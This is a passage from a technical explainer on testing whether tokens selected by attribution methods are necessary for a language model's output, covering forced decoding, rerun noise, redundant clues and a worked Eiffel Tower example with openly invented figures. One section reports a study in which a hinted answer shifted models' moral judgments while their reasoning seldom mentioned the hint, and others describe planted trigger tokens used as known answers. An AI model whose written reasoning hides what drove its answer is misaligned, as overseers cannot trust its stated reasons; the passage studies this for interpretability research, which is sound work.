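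With *forced decoding*, the model writes nothing new. The experimenter removes the selected tokens from the prompt, feeds the model its original answer one token at a time, and records the probability it gives each token. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, define the drop as the fall in the log-probability of the whole answer:

$$\text{drop} = \ln p(Y \mid X) - \ln p(Y \mid X \setminus r), \qquad \ln p(Y \mid X) = \sum_{t} \ln p(y_t \mid X, y_{<t})$$

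Here $X$ is the prompt, $Y$ the original answer, $r$ the selected set and $y_{<t}$ the answer tokens before $y_t$.

The sum can hide the one token that matters. Suppose a prompt contains "The signal is green and flashing" and asks for the signal's colour. The model answers "It's green.", which we treat as three tokens for simplicity: "It's", "green" and the full stop. The attribution method selects "green" and "flashing" from the prompt.

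| Answer token | Probability, full prompt | Probability, ablated prompt | Drop in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| It's | 0.50 | 0.90 | −0.59 |
| green | 0.90 | 0.30 | 1.10 |
| . | 0.60 | 0.95 | −0.46 |
| Whole answer | 0.270 | 0.257 | 0.05 |

Removing the two words makes "green" a third as likely. But it also makes "It's" more likely, because the model is less likely to open with the colour, and it makes the full stop more likely, because the model is less likely to continue with "and flashing". These increases offset almost all of the drop for "green".

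*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses an average over tokens, which only divides the 0.05 by three. In long answers, the sum can exaggerate many small losses, while the average can hide one large loss. If each of 200 tokens loses 0.01, the sum is 2, even though no token became much less likely. If one token loses 1.10 and the other 199 stay the same, the average is 0.0055.

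It is better to name the tokens that carry the answer (here "green") before the test and require the minimum drop on those. An experimenter who can't name them in advance can use the largest drop of any single token, but must then do the same for every control set, because the probability of some token in a long answer will fall after almost any edit. Cohen-Wang and colleagues score each sentence of a response separately, which is a reasonable compromise.

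### Comparing a newly written answer

Forced decoding measures the probability of an answer's exact wording. If an ablation makes the model more likely to write "The light is green", the probability of "It's green" falls even though the meaning is the same. The alternative is to generate a new answer from the ablated prompt and compare it with the original. This also works for commercial models that return only text.

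Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared answers in summarisation and question answering using several measures. These included the cosine similarity between embeddings of the two texts, BARTScore (the probability that a second language model assigns to the original answer when given the new one), and a model trained to judge whether one text follows from another. Some of these measures produced attribution scores close to those based on log-probability, which is encouraging for anyone without access to probabilities. However, measures that produce similar attribution scores can still give different results in a test that requires a fixed minimum drop.

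Similarity measures can also be wrong. The embeddings of "It's green" and "It's red" may be close because the two answers share most of their wording and their topic, even though they contradict each other. For short factual answers, it is simpler to generate many new answers and count how many state the original fact.

### Answers the model knows from training

Removing a source text may not change the answer if the model learned the same fact in training. Suppose a user asks where Marie Curie was born and includes an article containing the sentence "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw." Without that sentence, the model will probably still answer "Warsaw". The sentence correctly fails the necessity test because the model can answer without it, but the model may still have used it when it was there.

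*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* encountered this problem with WikiBio, a dataset of biographical facts. The models had to write biographies using only the supplied facts. The study removed the facts that each attribution method linked to one sentence of the biography. It then measured how much of that sentence survived, both in a newly written biography and by forced decoding, with lower scores meaning that less survived.

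| Facts removed | New text, Llama 3.1 8B | New text, Gemma 2 9B | Forced decoding, Llama 3.1 8B | Forced decoding, Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the study's method | 0.512 | 0.572 | 0.534 | 0.574 |
| Chosen by matching words | 0.542 | 0.602 | 0.197 | 0.247 |
| Random | 0.652 | 0.814 | 0.600 | 0.700 |

The study attributes the high scores in new text to the models filling in plausible content from memory. That probably happens, but the scoring rule may account for some of the high scores. A separate model judged whether the new biography supported or contradicted the original sentence, and the study discarded its third option, "neutral". A biography that leaves out a birthplace neither supports nor contradicts a sentence about it, so it could score near 0.5. A score of 0.512 therefore doesn't mean that half the content survived. A useful check would be to have the model write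 the biography from the person's name alone and score it the same way.

The forced-decoding score is normalised like Basu and Chakraborty's NSR, with 0 for an empty prompt and 1 for all the facts, so it subtracts most of what the model can predict without the facts. On Llama, removing the facts that shared words with the sentence eliminated about 80 percent of the prompt's contribution, compared with 40 percent for random facts. However, forced decoding favours verbatim wording, which gives word matching an advantage. The number of facts removed also depended on the method, so the random removals aren't controls of matched size.

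### The model's own words as input

Each token a model generates becomes part of the input for the next one. When a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir", the words "Le chien est" help it predict that an adjective comes next, while "black" determines which one. An attribution method can attribute "noir" to either the earlier French words or the English word "black".

In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) asks researchers to specify the score they explain, what they keep fixed, the output in question, how the model generates it, and which tokens can receive credit. Nguyen had OLMoE, a small open model, answer 120 factual questions in up to 16 tokens each, and applied Integrated Gradients to each answer token. By absolute value, the answer's earlier tokens received 29 percent of the credit, the question 25 percent, and the system prompt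 10 percent. The remaining 36 percent went to chat-template tokens, including an attention sink at the start.

Nguyen uses the term *self-attribution fallacy* for concluding that the question mattered less than what the model had already written, because the model wrote those earlier tokens in response to the question. When Nguyen kept them fixed and assigned credit only to prompt tokens, the ranking of the prompt tokens changed too. On average, only 56 percent of the top five prompt tokens stayed the same.

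The corresponding rule for a necessity test is to change only the eligible tokens, keep everything else fixed and rescore the original output. In Nguyen's deletion test, the method's ordering did better than random orderings for 91 percent of the answer tokens. But earlier answer tokens, such as "Le chien est", were also eligible. Deleting them may account for some of this success, so the result isn't strong evidence that the method found the right prompt tokens.

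### Keeping the reasoning fixed

Suppose the prompt is "A ticket costs 8 euros. How much do 6 tickets cost?" The model reasons "8 × 6 = 48" and answers "48". If the experimenter removes "8" from the question but leaves the reasoning in place, the probability of the answer may fall only from 0.99 to 0.98. The reasoning still contains the price and the result, so the drop greatly understates the role of "8" in the question. If the model has to redo its reasoning without the price, it will rarely reach 48.

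Scoring the reasoning as well as the answer recovers some of this effect. For a question $Q$, reasoning $R$ and answer $A$,

$$\ln p(R, A \mid Q) = \ln p(R \mid Q) + \ln p(A \mid Q, R)$$

Removing "8" from the question mainly lowers the first term, at the point where the reasoning first mentions the price. If the probability of "8" there falls from 0.95 to 0.05, its log-probability drops by 2.94. Later mentions barely change, because the first one is now part of the input. In a response of 300 tokens, this drop lowers the average log-probability by only 0.01.

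In their tests on images, Yuan and colleagues keep the model's response fixed and rescore all of it, including the reasoning, with

$$f = \exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \ln p(y_t \mid X', y_{<t})\right)$$

where $X'$ is the altered input and $n$ the number of generated tokens. This is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. It makes responses of different lengths comparable, but it also dilutes a large drop on one decisive token.

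Their method for computing attribution scores traces evidence through the generated reasoning. In one example, a police officer's cap affects the answer mostly through generated words such as "wearing" and "badge". The cap ranked 164th among 176 image patches when only direct links to the answer were counted, 51st when the single strongest path was followed, and 2nd when all paths were added up. Suppose the cap's direct link to the answer has a strength of 0.02, its link to "badge" 0.5, and the link from "badge" to the answer 0.6. Multiplying along the indirect path gives 0.30, fifteen times the direct link. A necessity test that scored only the answer, with "badge" still in the text, would miss most of this contribution.

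*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also explains a fixed response. Its signed token scores add up to the change in the response's log-probability when the experimenter masks all the context tokens under study. As with Integrated Gradients, matching that total isn't evidence that the scores rank the tokens correctly.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues remove parts of the reasoning itself, a method they call *thought attribution*. They keep the final answer fixed, block attention to sentences of the reasoning, and measure how much the answer's log-probability falls. This shows which sentences the model needed to read when it wrote the answer, but not whether it would have reached the same answer without writing them.

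### Behavioural counterfactuals

A fixed response can also reveal an influence that its text never mentions. In *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) gave two models stories about everyday moral conflicts and asked whether each story's author was in the wrong. One version of the prompt suggested that the author was. The suggestion lowered accuracy from 76.2 to 72.6 percent for Gemma-4-E4B-it and from 72.3 to 62.5 percent for DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. In a keyword-assisted search of 500 responses per model, they found explicit mentions of the suggestion in at least 4 responses from Gemma and 113 from DeepSeek.

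They ran the same response under both prompts and compared the next-token probabilities at every position. They then trained a small network to make the model under one prompt produce the probabilities it gives under the other. At each position, the network adds a vector, called an edit, to the model's internal activations halfway through its layers. The edits don't delete or replace any tokens, so this tests changes inside the model and is related to, but not the same as, the necessity test on input tokens.

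Im and colleagues scored the edits with Integrated Gradients, removed them one at a time, and measured how much the match between the two sets of probabilities worsened each time. In each response, they tested the five edits with the largest scores and five random ones.

| Model | Median rank correlation with the effect, Integrated Gradients | Median rank correlation with the effect, size of the edit |
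|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B-it | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 0.68 | 0.53 |

Integrated Gradients did better than assuming that larger edits matter more. But comparing top edits with random ones makes it fairly easy to get a high correlation. Suppose the top five scores are all positive and their edits all have larger effects than the random five. Even if the order within each group were determined by chance, the expected correlation would be 0.76. The results therefore suggest that the method can find influential edits, but not that it can rank them precisely. For DeepSeek, the edits closed only 47.8 percent of the gap between the two prompts, so the test misses about half of the suggestion's effect.

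Many of the highest-scoring edits were at whitespace, punctuation and the words of the question. In Gemma, 29.5 percent of four-space indents were among the top 5 percent of positions. An indent contains no evidence about who was in the wrong, so the model probably stores information from elsewhere at these positions. Deleting an indent from the reasoning could therefore change the answer by removing that stored information.

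### Writing the reasoning again

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, tested sentences of reasoning by letting the model continue without them. They used a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model and ten difficult mathematics problems, with one correct and one incorrect solution for each. Solutions averaged 144 sentences. For each sentence, they compared the final answers from 100 continuations that kept it with those from 100 that started just before it. In the second set, the model could write a different sentence, but it sometimes repeated the original.

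The 100 continuations without the sentence are the baseline, but the model often paraphrases the removed sentence. If it replaces "Let's convert the number to decimal" with "I'll convert it to decimal", we can't tell from similar answers whether the step was necessary. Bogdan and colleagues therefore kept only replacements that differed enough in meaning from the original, using the median similarity between sentences in their data as the cutoff. Because the model writes the replacement itself, the text is much more natural than a gap or a filler token.

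The filter doesn't stop the model from returning to the same idea two sentences later. The researchers acknowledge that several routes may lead to the same later sentence, and they didn't formally examine how the model corrects errors. Multiple routes or error correction could each make an important sentence look unnecessary.

Earlier work had often stopped the model partway through its reasoning and forced it to answer at once. When Bogdan and colleagues did the same, calculations had the largest effects. When they let the model finish its reasoning, sentences that set a plan or expressed doubt mattered more. A calculation often follows almost automatically from an earlier plan, so the plan has determined the answer before the model writes the calculation.

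In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, which suggests 20, but the first digit's binary form starts with a zero that doesn't count, so the correct answer is 19. The model was likely to answer 20 until its thirteenth sentence, which began a conversion to decimal. The share of continuations that reached 19 then rose sharply. Forcing the model to answer at that point didn't reveal the change, because it hadn't done the conversion yet.

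The same study compared rewriting with a test on fixed reasoning. In that test, the researchers blocked attention to each sentence, left the rest of the text in place and measured the change in later tokens. Across the 20 solutions, the average rank correlation between the two methods was 0.20, and 0.34 for sentences less than five apart. Bogdan and colleagues consider these correlations substantial because rewriting also captures indirect effects and involves random sampling. They are still too weak for a result on fixed reasoning to replace one on rewritten reasoning.

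Their importance measure is a KL divergence, which doesn't show whether removing a sentence makes the original answer more or less likely. A necessity test should instead measure how much the removal lowers the share of continuations that reach that answer. If 70 percent reach it with the sentence and 40 percent without it, the drop is 30 percentage points.

### Rerun noise and the smallest useful drop

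Forced decoding and rewriting both start by feeding stored text back into the model. This may not restore the exact state in which the model wrote the text, though researchers often assume it does. Computers round numbers, so the order of additions affects the last digits of a sum. That order depends on which other requests run at the same time, and on whether the model reads the text in blocks or generates it token by token.

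*Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (Matteson, 2026) measured the consequences on school mathematics problems. At points where the most likely next token was less than 2.7 times as likely as the runner-up, the experiment compared continuations after the model's original token with continuations after the best alternative. The difference in the share of correct final answers estimates how much the original token helped. Matteson computed every estimate three times with the same random seeds, twice from the model's saved internal state and once by feeding the text back in.

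The two runs from the saved state disagreed on whether the estimate was positive, negative or zero in 9 to 23 percent of the eligible cases, depending on the model and settings. Feeding the text back in raised disagreement by 14 to 28 percentage points. In the main experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, it rose from 15.1 to 33.8 percent. Most of these changes were to or from zero, and only 3.9 percent of the re-fed estimates switched between positive and negative. The errors were consistent with an average of zero, so they make conclusions about single tokens less reliable than averages over many tokens.

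When Matteson used software that always adds numbers in the same order, all three runs agreed exactly. Such software is worth using where possible, although Matteson confirmed the fix for only one model and setting.

The log-probabilities give a rough lower limit for the minimum drop. For the first token after each point, 90 percent of the shifts were at most 0.0037 between identical runs and 0.048 after re-feeding. Setting the minimum at three times this noise gives about 0.011 for identical runs and 0.14 after re-feeding.

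| Source of noise | 90th-percentile shift | Minimum drop in log-probability | Equivalent fall from a probability of 0.500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical rerun | 0.0037 | 0.011 | To 0.494 |
| Re-fed text | 0.048 | 0.144 | To 0.433 |

On ordinary software, a drop below about 0.14 on one closely contested token is therefore hardly worth testing. The minimum is higher for a sum over several tokens. If the errors are independent, the total error grows with the square root of the number of tokens, so the minimum for 25 tokens is about 0.72. If the errors all have the same sign, the minimum is 3.6.

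These values are only a starting point, because they come from one kind of problem and from tokens where the model was undecided. Matteson also never compared two re-fed runs with each other, which is the comparison needed when the experimenter re-feeds both the full and the ablated prompt. The experimenter can measure the noise directly by running each full prompt several times alongside different requests.

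Rewritten answers need a much larger minimum drop because sampling adds noise even when the software is repeatable. If about half of $K$ continuations reach the original answer both with and without the selected tokens, the standard error of the drop is $\sqrt{0.5/K}$. Two standard errors are 0.71 for the four continuations in Matteson's main experiment and 0.14 for the 100 in *Thought Anchors*. If the similarity filter leaves only 25 of the 100 baseline continuations, two standard errors rise to 0.22, so a test with a minimum drop of 0.20 would need more baseline continuations.

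## Redundant evidence, known answers and a complete worked test

The prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France, the city of" contains two clues to "Paris", "Eiffel Tower" and "capital of France". If an experimenter removes one clue, a language model can still predict "Paris" from the other, so the probability of "Paris" hardly changes and the removed clue fails the necessity test. As with the article about Marie Curie, this failure doesn't mean that the model didn't use the clue in the original prompt.

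*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) created such cases by planting code words that pushed a decision model towards the answer "immediate". With one code word in the input, deleting it lowered the probability of "immediate" from about 0.98 to below 0.01. With two code words, either of which was enough, deleting one left the probability between 0.97 and 0.999.

Redundancy also causes attribution methods to pick the wrong tokens. When any one of three code words was enough for the prediction, only 64 percent of leave-one-out's three top-ranked tokens were code words, because deleting one code word left the other two in place. The figure for LIME was 57 percent. Deleting a selected set that misses one of the three code words barely changes the output, so the set fails the test even if it contains the other two.

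LIME removes many tokens at once, which helps when there are only two clues. In an invented example, a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.92 on the full prompt, 0.88 without "Eiffel Tower", 0.86 without "capital" and "France", and 0.12 without all four words. Removing "Eiffel Tower" lowers the probability by 0.04 when the other clue is present and by 0.86 − 0.12 = 0.74 when it is missing. If half of LIME's altered copies lack the other clue, the average effect is 0.39, which is large enough to rank highly. With three alternative clues, removing one matters only when the other two are missing, which happens in a quarter of the copies.

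Some methods give repeated evidence little credit by design. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) proposes RISE, which scores each piece of context given everything else in the prompt. This helps find passages that add unique information. But if the decisive sentence appears twice, both copies can score low, and a necessity test based on those scores may never remove them together. It therefore makes sense to group near-duplicates before ranking and remove each group as a unit.

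### When tokens matter only together

The same study of code words also planted pairs that worked only when both words were present. Each word was therefore necessary, and deleting either one lowered the probability of "immediate" to almost zero. Leave-one-out ranked the two words highest every time.

The difference between these cases shows up in the *interaction* between two groups of tokens, $A$ and $B$. If $D$ is the drop from removing a group, then

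$$I(A,B) = D(A \cup B) - D(A) - D(B)$$

The interaction is zero if the groups contribute separately. For the two clues to "Paris", it is 0.80 − 0.04 − 0.06 = 0.70, because removing both causes a far larger drop than the sum of the separate drops. If two code words work only together, the drop is 0.98 whether one or both are missing, so the interaction is 0.98 − 0.98 − 0.98 = −0.98.

Saturation can also produce a positive interaction. In log-odds, the drops for the two clues are 0.45 and 0.63, and the drop for all four words is 4.43. The interaction is still 3.36, so saturation can't explain it.

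A selected set that contains only one of two alternative clues therefore fails the test. But if two tokens work only together, a set that contains just one of them passes, and the result doesn't show that the attribution method missed the other.

Measuring every interaction is impractical for long prompts, since 1,000 tokens form 499,500 pairs. *SPEX* (2025) relies on the observation that a few interactions often drive a language model's output. It can handle about 1,000 inputs but needs tens of thousands of model runs. *ProxySPEX* (2025) needs about a tenth as many because it uses the fact that large interactions usually come with smaller ones among the same inputs. Across four datasets, the inputs *ProxySPEX* chose influenced the output over 20 percent more than inputs chosen by scoring each one separately. Such a method is therefore worth using when a prompt is likely to contain overlapping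 evidence.

### Necessary sets, minimal sets and single tokens

A token is necessary on its own if removing it alone causes at least the minimum drop. A set of tokens is necessary if removing them all together causes at least that drop. A necessary set is *minimal* if no smaller set inside it is necessary.

Suppose a model answers "Paris" whenever the prompt contains both "Eiffel" and "Tower", or both "capital" and "France". If a prompt contains all four words, no single word is necessary, because removing one leaves the other pair intact. Removing one word from each pair stops the rule from applying, so there are four minimal necessary sets, such as "Eiffel" and "France". All four words also form a necessary set, but not a minimal one. A word can be missing from one minimal set even though the model can use it.

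Watson and colleagues define minimality for sufficient sets, which they consider more important than necessary sets in most applications. They call a set minimal if it reaches the required probability of producing the output and no preferable set, usually meaning a smaller one, does. In the example, the minimal sufficient sets are the two clues, and every necessary set contains at least one word from each.

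Real models don't always follow such simple rules. Watson and colleagues trained a recurrent network on film reviews, and it correctly labelled "you better choose paul verhoeven even watched" negative. When they replaced all the words except "choose" with an unknown token, the prediction stayed negative, and the same happened when they kept only "even". Yet replacing just one of these two words in the full text flipped the prediction to positive. Watson and colleagues call this prediction brittle because changing almost any word could flip it. Even when each of two words is sufficient, we can't assume they are redundant, because the prediction may change if one is missing.

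Checking whether a set of $k$ tokens is minimal can require testing all $2^k - 2$ smaller sets inside it, which is 14 sets for four tokens and 1,048,574 for 20. A faster procedure restores one token at a time and leaves it restored if the remaining removals still cause the minimum drop. This takes $k$ runs, but it can miss a smaller necessary set if removing more tokens sometimes raises the probability again.

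#### Scoring necessity and sufficiency separately

Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (*Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*, 2022) give each token two scores. To measure a token's necessity, they replace random groups of words that include it and record how often the prediction changes. To measure its sufficiency, they replace groups that exclude it and record how often the prediction stays the same. A version of GPT-2 trained on inoffensive text generates the replacements, and each token gets about 100 altered texts on average.

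The necessity score only approximates whether a token is necessary on its own, because some altered texts replace other tokens too. A token with a redundant partner therefore gets partial credit when both are replaced. To reduce this effect, the score gives an altered text with $k$ replaced tokens a weight proportional to $1/k$.

They applied the scores to six BERT classifiers that detect hate speech or abuse, using hateful test sentences about women and Muslims. The table compares three classifiers, which they trained on the Founta and Davidson datasets. Its last column gives the share of neutral or friendly sentences about the group that the classifier wrongly flagged.

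| Training data and labels | Word | Necessity | Sufficiency | SHAP | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founta, hate | women | 0.82 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 2% |
| Founta, hate | Muslims | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 78% |
| Founta, abuse | Muslims | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.39 | 78% |
| Davidson, abuse | Muslims | 0.83 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 22% |

The first classifier wrongly flagged 2 percent of harmless sentences about women and 78 percent of those about Muslims, although "women" and "Muslims" had similar necessity scores. A necessity test alone would have missed this bias, but the sufficiency scores reveal it, because the presence of "Muslims" was usually enough for a hateful label.

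SHAP, an attribution method that averages a token's effect over many combinations of other tokens, gave "Muslims" nearly the same score in the two abuse classifiers. But one classifier wrongly flagged more than three times as many harmless sentences as the other. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) also reports that many common attribution methods don't reliably identify either necessary or sufficient features.

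The replacements come from a model trained on inoffensive text, so they may add evidence against the hateful label and make the necessity scores too high. The scores are therefore safer for comparing words than for judging whether one word reaches a fixed minimum.

### A complete worked test

The following test of the Eiffel Tower prompt uses invented figures throughout. It ignores the comma and treats the 12 words as 12 tokens, all eligible. The experimenter fixes this plan before seeing any drops:

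1. Select the four words with the highest signed attribution scores.
2. Measure the probability that the next token is "Paris", and require a drop of at least 0.20.
3. Compare the selected set with every possible set of four words, and require a p-value of at most 0.05.
4. Run the test with deletion and again with padding tokens that the model can see, and require a pass both times.

The attribution method gives "Eiffel" a score of 0.30, "Tower" 0.24, "France" 0.22 and "capital" 0.15. The next word, "city", scores 0.06, so the selected set contains the first four. Deletion gives these results:

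| Words deleted | Probability of "Paris" | Drop | At least 0.20? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.92 | | |
| Eiffel, Tower | 0.88 | 0.04 | No |
| capital, France | 0.86 | 0.06 | No |
| Eiffel, France | 0.31 | 0.61 | Yes |
| Eiffel, Tower, capital, France | 0.12 | 0.80 | Yes |

Neither clue reaches the minimum alone, but the two together do. If the plan had specified two words instead of four, only "Eiffel" and "Tower" would have been selected, and the test would have failed.

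There are 495 ways to choose four words from 12. Four of the other 494 sets do at least as much damage as the selected set, so the p-value is 5/495, or about 0.01. The selected set passes the test under deletion.

The four other sets each contain "Eiffel", "France", "city" and one more word: "Tower", "capital", the first "The" or the last "of". Removing any of these sets breaks both clues and also removes the cue to name a city, so the large drops aren't evidence against the importance of "Eiffel" and "France".

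In a real test, it would be safer to exclude the first word, which may act as an attention sink, and the last, from which the model makes its prediction. That would leave ten eligible words, which form 210 sets of four. Three of the five damaging sets would remain, giving a p-value of 3/210, or 0.014, so excluding these words wouldn't change the conclusion.

The selected set isn't minimal. Deleting just "Eiffel" and "France" leaves "The Tower is in the capital of, the city of", which fits London as well as Paris, and the probability of "Paris" falls to 0.31. No single deletion causes the minimum drop, so these two words form a minimal necessary set. But the experimenter found this pair by looking at the drops, so it shouldn't be credited to the attribution method.

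#### When the second replacement disagrees

The experimenter then repeats the test, replacing the words with padding tokens instead of deleting them. The probability of "Paris" falls to 0.10, a drop of 0.82, which again exceeds the minimum. But 62 of the 495 sets now cause a drop at least as large, so the p-value is 62/495, or 0.125. The average drop over all sets is 0.47 with padding, compared with 0.09 with deletion.

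Under the plan, the selected set fails the overall test. The experimenter can report that the four words were necessary under deletion, but can't claim they were necessary regardless of the replacement used. The padding result doesn't show that the words were unnecessary. Padding seems to disrupt this model wherever it appears, so padding the selected words could do little more damage than padding others.

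Retrieval infill, which fills the gaps with words from other texts, could help explain the disagreement. The experimenter should report it as a follow-up and keep the original verdict, since a researcher who keeps trying replacements will eventually find a second one that passes. The two planned tests take 991 model runs, including one on the full prompt. That is practical for 12 words, but longer prompts will need random samples of control sets.

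Passing the test under both replacements would still not show that the words matter specifically for "Paris". Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found a similar problem with circuits, groups of internal components that researchers hold responsible for a task. In five language models, disabling a task's circuit usually reduced accuracy more than disabling random components of the same number and type. But disabling the circuits of other tasks reduced it almost as much, with an average difference of 0.7 percentage points for one method of finding circuits and 5.4 for another.

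A word like "city" could pass for the same reason, since the model needs it to predict any city. Measuring the drop in the logit difference between "Paris" and "London" would largely avoid this problem.

### What each outcome allows us to conclude

In the table below, the drop and the comparison with controls come from the main replacement method. The third column shows whether the second method gives the same results.

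| Drop | Compared with controls | Second method | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Above | Agrees | The output depended on this set, for this model and input |
| Large | Above | Disagrees | The set was necessary under the main replacement only |
| Large | Within | Agrees | The output is fragile, and these tokens matter no more than others |
| Large | Within | Disagrees | The main replacement may be too disruptive to detect a difference |
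| Small | Above | Agrees | The set has a slight effect, or the input contains another clue |
| Small | Above | Disagrees | The slight effect may come from the replacement |
| Small | Within | Agrees | There is no evidence that the set was necessary |
| Small | Within | Disagrees | Necessity is unproven, and the second result needs explaining |

The worked test belongs in the second row. A small drop never rules out redundancy, even when both methods agree. Before concluding that the model ignored the selected tokens, it is worth removing them together with other likely clues.

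The table leaves out negative drops, which fail the test. Liu and colleagues checked whether attribution methods get the direction of an effect right. They removed the input feature with the largest absolute score and compared the direction of the change in the prediction with the sign of the score. They tested nine attribution methods on nine datasets, and most of the methods often got the direction wrong. Raw attention did worst because attention weights can't be negative, so they can't mark a feature as opposing the prediction.

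A report of a necessity test should include:

- the model, the full input and the output tokens it scores
- the eligible tokens, the attribution method and the rule for set size
- the minimum drop and the reason for choosing it
- the selected drop, the number of control sets and how many of them matched or exceeded it, for every replacement method
- any smaller sets that also pass, and any larger sets tried after a failure

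### Checking the measures against known answers

A researcher usually can't verify a necessity result, because nobody knows which words a trained network really needed. Chan and colleagues therefore relied on random scores for their comparison of measures. It estimates what they call *diagnosticity*:

$$\mathcal{D}(F) = P(u \succ_F v \mid u \succ v)$$

This is the probability that explanation $u$ scores better than explanation $v$ on a measure $F$ when $u$ is more faithful. They assumed that an explanation from a real attribution method is almost always more faithful than random scores.

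Comprehensiveness did about as well for a small convolutional network (75.5 percent) as for BERT (76.7 percent). Sufficiency scored 75.1 percent for the convolutional network and 73.6 percent for BERT. Both measures needed at most five model runs per explanation. Two other measures, which compare the attribution scores with a series of single changes, needed 87 runs on average and did no better for BERT.

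The true accuracy could be higher, because real methods sometimes produce useless explanations. If 30 percent of the real explanations were no better than random scores, a perfect measure would rank those higher only half the time and reach 85 percent overall. The true accuracy could also be lower, because about a sixth of the real explanations came from leave-one-out, which deletes words just as comprehensiveness does, so the comparison somewhat favours comprehensiveness. The result supports using the drop as a measure, but a random ranking doesn't provide a known answer to check it against.

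#### Planted shortcuts

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, created known answers by changing the training data. They copied some of the texts, inserted invented tokens and set each label according to a rule, which added 20 percent to the data. They tried three rules:

- One token determines the label.
- One token determines the label, but only if a certain second token is also present.
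- The order of two tokens determines the label.

They then checked that the models had learned the rules. On test texts where only the inserted tokens predicted the label, BERT reached at least 99.7 percent accuracy, while models trained on the original data got 50 percent. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by at most 0.6 points on average, so the models were still realistic classifiers.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that this establishes what the model relies on, which human annotations can't do. Another option, which *Unifying VXAI* (2025) lists among the established checks, is to test the attribution method on a model simple enough to read, such as a decision tree or a linear regression. But a method that works on a decision tree may still fail on a neural network.

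The table shows the share of planted tokens, from 0 to 1, that each attribution method ranked at the top for short film reviews. An LSTM is an older type of recurrent network. "Gradient size" is the length of the gradient vector, and "gradient × input" multiplies the gradient by the token's embedding.

| Model | Method | One token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Gradient size | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
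| BERT | Gradient × input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| BERT | LIME | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| LSTM | Gradient size | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| LSTM | Gradient × input | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| LSTM | LIME | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

Gradient size was nearly perfect for BERT, but for the LSTM it found only half of the tokens in the two-token rules. Gradient × input did much better for the LSTM than for BERT. A method that finds a single planted token can therefore miss half of a pair, and a method that works on one kind of model can fail on another. The gradient results for BERT may not hold for current decoder models.

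Bastings and colleagues used their data to test rankings, but it could also validate a necessity test. The planted tokens should pass, and sets without them should usually fail. However, the rule sets the label regardless of what the review says, so in about half of the reviews the original words support the same label, and removing the planted tokens may change nothing. They also built test sets in which the planted tokens always contradict the review. Those are better for validating a necessity test because the original words don't support the label set by the rule.

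*RIFT* (2026) notes that researchers have rarely compared token attributions with causal effects in decoder models, and that the few existing checks found moderate to weak agreement for one attention-based method. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) tested several measures of faithful reasoning on two models whose correct order was known from a separate criterion. The measure of necessity based on KL divergence distinguished the models clearly but put them in the wrong order, so a statistically significant difference does not show that a measure ranks models correctly.

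#### Edited models with different reasons

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) tested measures of faithfulness for explanations written in ordinary language in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*. They edited what a model knows to create two versions that should give the same answer for different reasons. For example, when asked whether Rihanna is a singer, both versions should answer "no", one because it treats her as a researcher and the other because it treats her as a lawyer. An explanation that mentions research is then faithful to the first version but not the second. A good measure should score the faithful explanation higher.

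The evaluation covered seven measures on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, with four tasks for each model. Random guessing would score 0.50. The table gives the results for three measures that alter the model's written reasoning and check how its answer changes.

| Change to the reasoning | Fact checking, Qwen | Fact checking, Gemma | Object counting, Qwen | Object counting, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
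| Cut it short | 0.752 | 0.416 | 0.468 | 0.286 |
| Replace it with dots | 0.824 | 0.280 | 0.432 | 0.266 |
| Paraphrase it | 0.561 | 0.563 | 0.609 | 0.581 |

Replacing the reasoning with dots identified the faithful explanation 82 percent of the time for Qwen but only 28 percent for Gemma. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that incomplete or nonsensical text may disrupt the models for reasons unrelated to faithfulness, the same problem that affects token removal. Paraphrasing, which keeps the text natural, was the most reliable measure. It scored significantly above 0.50 in five of eight cases, but its highest score was 0.609. No measure beat chance on every task with both models, and none beat it significantly on questions that need several steps of reasoning.

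Measures with a yes-or-no result did especially badly. Cutting the reasoning short scored 0.752 on Qwen's fact checking when Zaman and Srivastava measured the change in probability, but 0.030 when they recorded only whether the answer changed. Ties probably explain most of that gap. They count as failures here, as they did for the flip measures that Chan and colleagues tested, so chance is well below 0.50 for these measures.

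These results don't transfer directly to token scores, because the measures score written explanations and most of them have no matched control sets. The known answers are also uncertain. Zaman and Srivastava checked whether each edited model assigned a higher probability to its supposedly faithful explanation than to the unfaithful one. The models nearly always did for fact checking, but did so less than half the time on a task about capital cities. The edits for that task had probably failed to override what the models had already learned, so its scores are little evidence for or against any measure.
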